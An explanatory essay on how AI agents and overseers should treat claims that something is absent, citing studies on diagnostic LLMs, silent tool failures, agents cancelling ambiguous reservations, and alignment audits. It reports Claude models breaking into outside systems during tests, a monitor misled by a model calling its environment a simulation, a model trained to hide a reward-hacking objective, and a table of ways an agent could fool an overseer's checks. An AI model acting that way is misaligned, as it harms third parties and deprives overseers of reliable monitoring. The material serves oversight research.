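A model can also fail to use a real negative finding it has been given. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four models 56 published cases. Half the patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and half had relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage in several parts of the body. The models first read the history and proposed three diagnoses, then received the examination and test results and gave a final answer.

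Two raters read the models' reasoning in every case with a wrong final diagnosis and sorted the errors into five types. One type was neglect of negative evidence, in which the model did not account for findings that should have ruled out a diagnosis, such as a negative laboratory result. A wrong diagnosis could involve several types.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses of relapsing polychondritis (of 28) | Errors coded as neglect of negative evidence |
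|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 5 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 21 | 5 |

Neglect of negative evidence was the most common error for the rare disease, relapsing polychondritis, at 21 of 61 errors (34.4%). It accounted for none of the 12 errors for COPD, most of which came from overlooking a feature of the disease. This contrast makes sense because the models usually put COPD first from the history alone, so they rarely needed a negative result to correct themselves. Relapsing polychondritis resembles many illnesses that are more common, and doctors diagnose it partly by ruling those out.

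The raters agreed closely, but their codes don't establish that neglecting negative results caused the wrong answers. They coded only the failures, so a model may have ignored negative results just as often in the cases it got right. A written chain of reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. A more convincing test would be to change a negative result to a positive one and see whether the diagnosis changed. Wang and colleagues ran each case only once, on models from early 2025, and describe the differences between models as preliminary.

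### Partial results that look complete

Agents often get their negative findings from software, which can lose information. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined this in ToolUniverse, a system that connects AI agents to biological databases. A request passes through a wrapper, code that adapts a database for agents, and then through the database's API, the interface it offers to other programs. Either layer can drop part of the answer.

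Singh and colleagues use the term *silent failure* for a request that appears to succeed but returns a result that is not good enough for the task, without any warning to the agent or the user. In their example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports on "the records". This search covers 10% of the database. If the record someone wants is equally likely to be anywhere in the database, not finding it is hardly any evidence that it doesn't exist, with a likelihood ratio of at least 0.9. An agent that concludes "there is no such record" treats the ratio as 0.

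To find such failures, a model compared the databases' documentation with what the agent could access and proposed likely problems. An agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then carried out requests that would expose them. Two authors manually checked 198 test cases across 15 databases and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the APIs and 25 to the wrappers.

Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences. For example, BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returned an empty "organism" field for an entry whose organism appears elsewhere on its website. AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows each peptide's predicted activity on its website but not in its API. An agent that relied on these results could wrongly report that the databases had no organism or predicted activity on record. The API for EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data,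 limited the number of results, and the agent presented the ones it received as complete.

Problems with searching, filtering or ranking came next, with 20 occurrences, and they can also make something absent look present. The search in ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, returns similar names as well as exact matches. In one test, it couldn't distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it. An agent could therefore report data on the modified molecule when the database had data only on the ordinary one.

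The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete. The test cases targeted suspected weaknesses, so the 91 failures in 198 cases don't mean that 46% of ordinary requests fail. Some of the 91, such as a misread statistical score, are also unrelated to absence. The audit shows that these failures exist in widely used scientific databases and that most of them began before the agent had anything to interpret.

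### When one result could mean one or two

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when a lookup hides something. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match that name. To cancel one safely, the agent needs evidence that no other reservation matches. The researchers varied what the search returned and counted how often the agent went ahead. They tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and 36 earlier models on 16 such tasks.

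| What the search returns | Earlier models go ahead | Newest models go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
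| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When nothing signalled the second reservation, even the newest models went ahead almost every time. No amount of intelligence would have helped them, as Zhao and colleagues prove with a simple bound. Let p₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking the user anything when one record matches, and p₂ the same probability when two match. If everything the agent may look up has the same distribution in both situations, then

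p₁ = p₂

for any agent. If what it sees differs slightly between the situations, then |p₁ − p₂| ≤ d. Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of possible transcripts.

This is the problem of the friend who covers up bear tracks. An agent could still be safe by asking every time, but it would then ask just as often when only one reservation exists. An added instruction has the same limitation. Telling the earlier models to do only what the user's words authorised made many of them more cautious with an unmarked first match, but each model acted about equally often whether one or two records existed. With a count of two, the same instruction reduced how often the models went ahead from 54% of cases to 9%.

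The earlier models also made avoidable errors. Most could report the number of reservations correctly when asked, yet most of those still cancelled in at least a quarter of their runs. Knowing that a second reservation existed apparently didn't stop them, but models that looked it up rarely cancelled. The newest models always looked it up. Raising the reasoning effort of one older model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high increased the share of runs in which it looked up the second reservation from under 10% to over 90%.

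Sometimes the user makes the claim of absence. In another set of tasks, the user asks the agent to deactivate Maria Gonzalez's account and adds that she is not assigned to any project, but the record shows one. The earlier models went ahead in 67% of cases without the user's statement and in only 28% with it, because they then had a claim to check against the record. But when the user added "there is only one flight reservation" to the other request, models went ahead more often, in 78% of cases instead of 65%, although the search result showed a count of two. So the models tended to check a claim of absence against the record they were about to change, but to accept one about a record they hadn't opened.

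These errors can do damage in longer conversations. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a standard test of customer-service agents. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, the earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

### No answer because there was no search

*Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) shows that an agent that gives no answer can seem careful when it is not. The researchers tested three systems on 150 questions about companies in six African countries. Sixty-six of the questions were about a named company, such as whether it was operating and where it had its head office. The researchers had invented 24 of the 66 names, so the right response to those questions was to give no information.

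Two simple systems searched either the web or a fixed set of pages and answered from the top five results. Neither gave any information about the invented companies. The third system, Konexium, was a more elaborate agent pipeline that the researchers had built. It gave no information for 19 of the 24 invented names, an apparent success rate of 79%, but it had not started any research on those 19. For the other five, it searched and reported different, real companies. It therefore never concluded from a search that there was nothing to report.

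Konexium started no research on 45 of the 66 named companies, so 26 of those must have been real. That is 62% of the real companies, compared with 79% of the invented ones. A lack of research therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.62 / 0.79, or 0.78, for the hypothesis that the company exists. Someone who thought there was an even chance that a company was real should still put the chance at 44% after learning that Konexium had not researched it.

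Konexium's blanks for individual facts, such as a website or city, were also almost uninformative. No public answer existed for 52% of the fields it left blank, compared with 47% (176 of 374) of all the fields the researchers could settle. For the system that searched the web, no public answer existed for 85% of the fields it left blank.

*Abstention recall*, a common score for such systems, would have hidden the problem. It measures the share of unanswerable fields that a system leaves blank. Konexium scored 89% overall, but only 55% on the questions for which it did some research. A benchmark that rewards leaving fields blank should also measure whether the system searched for an answer.

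Konexium was an unreleased product. An AI judge labelled the answers, and Gibba and colleagues report that their human check of that judge failed. The number of questions on which the pipeline started no research does not depend on the judge.

### Reporting something where there is nothing

Konexium made the opposite error with the five invented companies it did research. Asked about the fictitious "Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd", it reported 17 other firms. Most of the firms it substituted in these cases offered consulting, outsourcing or company registration. Gibba and colleagues suspect that it read a question about whether a company was registered as a request for firms that handle registrations. Each firm may be real and correctly described, but none of them is the company in the question. A research assistant that made this error when searching for earlier work would list papers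 on neighbouring topics and suggest that somebody had already answered the question.

Chest X-rays are a simpler case, because a normal image has nothing abnormal to report. Wang and Li asked six models for a description, a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer about 153 normal images. Five of the models invented an abnormality in 43% to 89% of their answers. The exception, at 7.6%, was BiomedCLIP, which matches images to a fixed list of findings and writes no text. A third of the answers were responses to requests for a diagnosis, which invite speculation when nothing is wrong. Even so, these rates are high for mistakes that could lead to unnecessary treatment.

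The same model can make both errors. Qwen2-VL usually answered "no" to direct questions and missed most of the findings that were present, but it also invented findings in 43.4% of its answers about normal images. Which error it made changed with the task, as it did for the models in CROWN-QA and ClosureBench.

The scribes also filled gaps in both directions. In a recorded consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the question about allergies is inaudible, so the only accurate entry would be "answer inaudible". Scribe B's note instead records an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. An entry of "no known allergies" would have had no more basis, and a patient who was allergic might have received the drug.

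### Tool design, training and template text

The evidence is strongest for tool design as a cause, because researchers changed the tools and saw the behaviour change. Zhao and colleagues controlled what each search returned. The earlier models that reliably acted when only one record existed went ahead about 40 percentage points less often when the search listed both matches instead of giving a count. Konexium and the two simpler systems all used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the pipeline around the model must explain why Konexium failed to search. The study doesn't identify which part of the pipeline was responsible.

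The model matters as well as the tool design. Given the same note that other reservations might match, the earlier models went ahead 79% of the time and the newest ones 3% to 14%. The difference could come from their training, their size or how long they reason.

Sivanathan and colleagues blame training for the failures in triage. They argue that a model learns first to continue text in the most probable way and then to please its users, and that neither goal teaches it that missing a bleed is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. They offer no experiment to support this, and the claim seems too sweeping, because the newest models presumably went through broadly similar stages of training and yet respond well to a sign that something is missing.

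There is better evidence that different training can help. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good results. The model held simulated consultations of up to 60 messages with patients played by another language model. Some patients withheld information unless the model asked for it directly. The reward depended on, among other things, the diagnosis, the treatment plan and how completely the model had screened for other problems, with penalties for safety errors.

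With difficult patients, the trained model missed 31% fewer warning signs than the original, and its diagnostic accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. This shows that rewards can teach a model to look for what a patient has not mentioned. It doesn't show that poor rewards caused the original failure, since training can improve a skill whatever the reason it was missing. The reward also combined many goals, so we can't credit the result to the screening part alone. Both the training and this test used simulated patients, and the researchers, most of whom work at Google, say trials in real clinical settings are still needed.

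Asking more questions may not be enough. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. They contrast this with a randomised study of 13,917 people, in which agents that systematically asked about symptoms did better than agents that let the user lead.

Template text is a plausible cause of the scribes' invented examinations. A standard clinical note has a heading for the physical examination, and a model that has seen many such notes may fill it in even when there was no examination. There is a hint of this in the audit, where all 78 findings in the three groups about examinations, unasked history and false denials came from Scribes B and C, although Scribe A wrote half of the notes. Scribe A instead left out diagnoses that the clinician had stated. All 53 findings in that group came from Scribe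 A, across both of its note formats.

So the invented examinations depend on the product and are not an inevitable result of using a language model. But this comparison can't show whether template text contributes to them, because Scribe A received written transcripts while B and C received replayed audio, and the products may also differ in their models and instructions. Testing the role of template text would require giving the same scribe the same consultation with and without an examination heading.

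## How can an overseer check a claim that something is absent?

Suppose an AI agent searches 10,000 emails from a car maker's customers for complaints about the brakes. It finds 20 and reports that there are no others. An overseer can confirm the 20 by reading them, but would have to read the remaining 9,980 emails to confirm in the same way that there are no others.

A claim of absence covers every place where the thing could be, so it can't be proved with one example, as a claim of presence can. A single overlooked complaint would refute the agent's claim, but the overseer has to find it first. An overseer who rereads a random 10% of the rejected emails has only a 10% chance of seeing any particular complaint that the agent missed. A few kinds of claim have a short proof that makes rereading unnecessary. For the rest, the overseer can estimate how much the search probably missed.

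### Absences that a proof can settle

If a list is in order, two neighbouring entries can prove that an item is missing. Suppose a register of approvals is alphabetical and somebody wants to know whether it includes Garcia. If the entry right after Gagnon is Gibson, Garcia isn't in the register. This works however long the register is.

The internet's naming system uses the same method to prove that a domain name does not exist. *Resource Records for the DNS Security Extensions* (Arends and colleagues, 2005) specifies a record that contains an existing name and the next one in order. If someone asks for a name that would fall between them, the server replies with that record and the domain owner's digital signature. A dishonest server can't forge the signature, so it can't hide a name that exists.

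The proof fails if the list is out of order, because Garcia could then be at the end. Somebody therefore has to check the order once and be able to detect any later change to the list. A *Merkle tree* makes such changes detectable. A program computes a short fingerprint for each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one is left. Changing, moving or inserting any entry would change that last fingerprint. In a list of a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to verify one entry and its position, so an overseer can check two neighbours without downloading the whole list.

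Such a proof covers only the exact entry, so Garcia's approval could still be in the register under another spelling. It also can't show that the register contains every approval.

Machine-checkable proofs can also show that a problem has no solution. A *SAT solver* takes a formula made of yes-or-no variables and looks for values that make it true. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If there are none, the solver can write out a chain of reasoning that ends in a contradiction, and a simpler program can check each step.

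For example, suppose a work rota has to satisfy four rules:

1. Ann or Ben works.
2. If Ben works, Ann works.
3. If Ann works, Cal works.
4. Ann and Cal do not both work.

No rota satisfies the rules, because rules 1 and 2 imply that Ann must work, and rules 3 and 4 imply that she can't. This contradiction makes it unnecessary to try all eight combinations of three people working or staying at home.

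Proofs of absence can be enormous. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether the whole numbers could be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² were all the same colour. The numbers up to 7,824 can be, and a list of their colours, which would fit on a few pages, proves it. The proof that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. A proof that tried every colouring would be far larger still, since the number of colourings has 2,356 digits.

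Even some simple impossibilities have no short proof of this kind. In *The Intractability of Resolution*, Haken (1985) studied formulas stating that each pigeon in a group can have its own hole when there is one hole too few. He showed that proving these formulas impossible with steps like those in the rota example takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Richer proof systems have short proofs for these formulas, but nobody knows a system that has short proofs for every impossible formula.

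An overseer who has a valid proof doesn't need to trust the solver that produced it, but does need to trust the formula. If the rota's author forgot that Dee can work, the proof is still correct, but the conclusion "we can't staff this shift" is wrong.

### Read the log before calculating anything

The 10,000 emails aren't sorted in a way that would let an overseer rule out a missed complaint by checking two neighbouring emails, and no formula defines what counts as a complaint. So the overseer has to judge the search, and the easiest way to start is to read its log.

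A useful log lists the search terms, the filters, the number of emails opened and any errors. An overseer may learn from it that the agent searched for "brake" but never for "wouldn't stop", that it skipped attachments, or that the search tool cut off its results at 1,000. If the agent opened only 8,000 of the 10,000 emails, it read about 80% of the complaints, assuming they are equally common in the rest. Even if it recognises 90% of the complaints it reads, it would find only about 72% of all the complaints.

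The log has to come from the email system, because an agent's own summary of what it did is another claim to check and could include a made-up report of finding nothing. Even a trustworthy log shows only where the agent looked, so the overseer still needs to know how many complaints the agent would recognise.

### Plant some complaints

An overseer can estimate the agent's sensitivity, the share of relevant complaints it finds, by planting some in the archive and counting how many it catches. If it finds 45 of 50, its estimated sensitivity is 90%. With only 50 planted complaints, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 78% to 97%.

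At 90% sensitivity, the 20 real complaints the agent found would be 90% of the total, so it would have missed about two. At 78% it would have missed about six, and at 97% fewer than one. The test is also useful if the agent found no real complaints. At 90% sensitivity, the agent would miss a single complaint 10% of the time, but if there were three, it would miss all of them only 0.1% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

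These figures assume that the planted complaints are as hard to find as real ones. An overseer might write "my brakes are faulty", while a customer writes "the pedal goes to the floor and I nearly hit the gate". The overseer can reduce this problem by copying old complaints from another archive or by removing the obvious keywords. If the planted complaints are still clearly easier to find, the share the agent finds is useful as an upper limit on the share of real ones it finds. An agent that misses 5 of 50 easy complaints probably misses more than 10% of the real ones.

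Planting targets can also change how searchers behave. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an overseer plants enough targets to make them common, human searchers may therefore do better in the test than in their normal work. The experiment doesn't show whether AI agents behave the same way, but keeping planted targets rare avoids the problem.

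### Search again independently

Real complaints can take the place of planted ones if somebody else searches the same archive. Suppose a person who hasn't seen the agent's results finds 15 complaints, and 12 of them are among the agent's 20. The agent therefore found 12 of the person's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the complaints, the total is 20 / 0.8 = 25. In general:

estimated total = (found by the agent × found by the person) / found by both

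Between them, the agent and the person found 23 different complaints, which leaves about two that neither found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 23 to 28 complaints in total.

The planted complaints suggested a sensitivity of 90%, and the double search suggests 80%. The difference could easily be chance, since 12 out of 15 is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 52% to 96%. We would also expect this difference if the planted complaints were too easy to find.

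The calculation assumes that finding a complaint in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other. The estimate is usually too low because some complaints are hard for any search to find. Suppose the archive also contains 15 handwritten letters, scanned as images, that neither search could read. The true total is then 40, but the estimate is still 25 because the letters don't affect the results of either search. The estimate can also be too high. If the person had concentrated on emails that the agent was likely to miss, the overlap might have been only five, and the estimate would have been 60.

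Using another language model for the second search is inexpensive but risky, since models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard's data, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A person, or a program that uses a different search method, is less likely to miss the same things.

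This check can't estimate anything if both searches find nothing, because the formula then divides zero by zero. It is suited to the claim "there are no others", but to check the claim "there are none", the overseer needs planted cases or a sample of the emails themselves.

### Sample what the agent rejected

An overseer can also read a random sample of the 9,980 emails that the agent rejected. If a sample of 300 contains no complaints, the overseer can be 95% confident that complaints make up less than about 1% of the rejected emails. If the rate were 1%, the probability of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

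For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same answer as the full calculation. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* A surgeon who has done an operation 30 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10%.

Random sampling is a good way to check whether a search missed many items, but a poor way to check whether it missed any. After a clean sample of 300, the 1% bound still allows for about 100 missed complaints among the 9,980 emails, five times as many as the agent found. The double search suggested that the agent had missed five. If so, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them 86% of the time, and the overseer would have to read about 4,500 emails for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

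The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every complaint in the sample. If the reader notices only 90% of them, the bound rises to 1.1%. The sample must also be random, though the overseer can search separately for likely complaints. Reading every rejected email that mentions stopping or a pedal would probably find more complaints than reading 300 random emails, but it wouldn't give a bound on complaints in the unread emails.

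### "No significant difference"

Many claims of absence come from comparisons. An AI system that summarises medical research may report that a drug "has no effect" because a trial found no statistically significant difference between patients who took it and those who did not. A difference is usually called significant if one at least that large would appear in fewer than 5% of trials of a drug that does nothing.

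Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling trials without a significant difference "negative". The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one. In their example, a trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they studied only 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

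Altman and Bland put that trial's chance of detecting the difference it was looking for at 5%. This chance is the trial's power, or sensitivity. A test at the 5% level also gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so its specificity is 95%. The likelihood ratio of the non-significant result is therefore (1 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 1, which means the result was no evidence against that difference.

Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Taken together, the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but only five were significant on their own. Anyone who counted the other 19 as evidence of no effect would have rejected a treatment that saves lives, and doctors were in fact slow to adopt it.

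An *equivalence test* can support a claim of no important difference. Before looking at the data, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. The usual test at the 5% level then supports the claim only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin.

Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot and regards a difference of up to 3 percentage points in unsafe answers as unimportant.

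| Conversations with each version | Unsafe answers, old and new | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the change | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% and 11% | No | −6.1 to +8.1 points | No |
| 2,000 | 10% and 11% | No | −0.6 to +2.6 points | Yes |

Neither comparison finds a significant difference, but only the larger one supports the claim that the new version is about as safe as the old. Even then, the company has shown only that any difference is small. People could also dispute the 3-point margin, which would be large if the unsafe answers were instructions for making a weapon.

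### When the system chooses what the overseer sees

The statistical checks work when the agent is only careless. But an agent that controls what the overseer sees can defeat them if it wants to hide something or if training has accidentally rewarded it for looking thorough.

| Check | How the agent could defeat it | What the overseer has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Leave out or invent entries | The program that writes the log |
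| Planted complaints | Recognise them and report those | Their wording and location |
| Second search | Supply only some of the emails | Access to the whole archive |
| Sample of rejected emails | Choose harmless ones | The full list of emails and the random draw |

If the agent has hidden 100 complaints among the rejected emails, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one about 95% of the time. If the agent picks the 300 emails instead, it can make sure the sample contains none. The overseer then sees a clean sample whether or not complaints are hidden, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a larger sample doesn't help.

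The overseer can make cheating harder by having the agent record a verdict on every email before anyone draws the sample. If the sample then turns up a complaint among the rejected emails, the agent can't explain away the miss by changing its verdict. A hash of the full list of verdicts, such as a Merkle root, would show whether anyone changed them later.

A proof of impossibility needs less protection, because the checker will reject any invalid step, whoever wrote the proof. But an agent could still prove the wrong thing, for instance by leaving a rule out of the formula or sorting an incomplete list. The overseer therefore has to supply the formula or list, or check it separately.

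### No sign of dangerous misalignment

An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. When a developer finds no sign of dangerous misalignment, that negative finding is about an enormous number of possible situations, and the model itself may influence what the developer sees.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes such an argument about Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. It then claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment limited to certain contexts is low.

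The later claims depend heavily on the one about covert capabilities. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, the tests would come out clean whether or not it misbehaved, just as the snow looks clean when the friend at the cabin covers up bear tracks. The claim about covert capabilities is therefore largely a claim about how sensitive the tests are. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or some misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. A clean result is also weaker evidence if a model suspects it is being tested, since it may then behave better than in real use.

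METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published an outside review of this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

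An overseer can agree with a conclusion and still doubt the search behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned before anyone tests it. If the tests would detect this 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1%. If they would detect it only half the time, the chance is still 5.3%. An overseer with little confidence in the tests can still think harm is unlikely because the model isn't capable enough to cause it. That reason will become weaker as models improve, and a new model would then need better tests than the last one did.

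Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

### An incident that the search missed

Anthropic's own search for security incidents shows how a large search can fail through poor coverage. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have been online.

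An AI agent had helped to select those transcripts but overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The incident was not in the original 141,000 transcripts, so scanning those more carefully could not have found it.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. The break-in had already happened in January, but nobody had found it when METR wrote its review. It happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict the record of public use that METR cited.

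Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is a little like finding planted complaints, but it is a weak test of sensitivity, because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents are also easier to find than unknown ones if the people who designed the search had them in mind. Checking a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag would help show whether it missed other kinds of evidence that a model was online.

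A model that influences what its overseer sees can mislead the overseer. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

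Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has since added such a test but thinks other gaps probably remain.

### Planting a hidden objective

An overseer can test an alignment audit the same way as an email search, by planting something for it to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

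The objective involved a *reward model*, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. It learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, and also exploited flaws it had only read about. The researchers then trained it to hide this objective when people asked about it.

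Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. This suggests that access matters a great deal, because a conversation shows only what the model writes. But only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also reflect its skill or luck.

Four teams are too few to give a useful estimate of how sensitive audits are. With three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The planted objective may also have been easier to find than one that arose by accident, because the training data contained documents about it, which might not exist for an accidental one. All four teams investigated the same model, which had a hidden objective, so the exercise can't measure how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that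 has none. An overseer would also need this false alarm rate to calculate how much a clean audit should count.

### What outside readers can check

Most readers of a safety claim can't run any of these checks and have to rely on evidence that the developer agreed to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves.

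In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators. Her criticism seems right for the claim "no sign of dangerous misalignment", which gives no rate and doesn't define a sign. A claim that reviewers read 3,000 random transcripts and found no attempt to disable monitoring would be much easier to check. It would also make the limits of the evidence clear, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 1,000, or 481,000 attempts in a collection of 481 million transcripts.

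## How should an explanation state that something is absent?

Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page on 2 March. On 14 April the company asks an AI agent whether anybody has used the password to get into the employee's email account. The agent answers, "No evidence of a breach, so the account is safe."

A reader can't tell from this whether the agent read six weeks of logs or opened nothing. If the agent did search, it could have written something like this instead (the details are invented):

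| Part of the claim | What the agent could write |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis it counts against | Somebody used the stolen password to sign in between 2 March and 14 April. |
| Expected sign, and why | A sign-in from an unfamiliar device, because a thief would normally use their own computer. |
| Where and how the agent looked | All 212 entries in the account's sign-in log on 14 April, compared with the employee's two registered devices. |
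| What the search could have missed | Sign-ins from 2 to 14 March, because the company deletes log entries after 30 days. Also any sign-in through the employee's own laptop, if it has malware. |
| Result | No unfamiliar device. One sign-in came from a hotel, on a registered laptop, and the employee's calendar shows a trip there. |
| What would overturn it | An unfamiliar sign-in in the email provider's own records, which go back 90 days. |

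Written this way, the finding no longer supports "the account is safe", because the log is missing the 13 days right after the theft, when a thief was most likely to try the password. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a break-in before the search, and the agent would spot 90% of the intruders who appear in the log. If the log were complete, finding nothing would lower the chance of a break-in to 2.4%. If 70% of intruders would have come and gone during the missing days, finding nothing would lower it only to 15%.

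Each part lets a reader catch a different error. Naming the hypothesis stops people from applying the result to a question the agent never investigated, such as whether a former colleague still has access. Explaining why the sign was expected lets readers notice when it is useless. If the agent had checked only that nobody had changed the password, a reader could object that a thief who wants to read email quietly has no reason to change it.

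Readers can use the details of the search to spot a wrong log, a skipped page or a search that never took place, and they can compare the 212 entries with the log itself. They can use the list of possible misses to spot an incomplete record. The result should include anything suspicious that the agent dismissed, because a reader may know, for example, that the employee cancelled the trip to the hotel. The explanation should also name what would overturn the claim, since that is the most useful thing for the reader to check next. If no finding could overturn the claim, it doesn't depend on the search.

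A reader with little time needs only the result, the most serious gap and what to do about it:

> No unfamiliar device has signed in since 15 March. The log for 2–14 March is gone, so somebody could have got in then. I recommend changing the password, signing out all devices and asking the email provider for its records.

The full version can sit behind a link.

### How systematic reviews report a search

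Researchers who write systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the studies on a question, have long had to describe what their searches covered. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) provides a 16-item checklist for doing so. Reviewers who follow it report every database, the date of each search, any limits they applied, the number of records each source returned and the search terms, "copied and pasted exactly as run".

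These details affect what a search can find. The medical database MEDLINE added over 900,000 records in one year, so a search reported without a date could have missed a large amount of recent work. Limits can also hide studies, because the staff who label records may take six months or longer to reach a new article. A search restricted to records labelled as randomised trials can therefore miss the latest trials. One of the checklist's model entries, for a Google search, gives the date, the search terms and how many results the reviewers screened (the titles on the first five pages, 50 records in all), so readers know that the reviewers did not screen later results.

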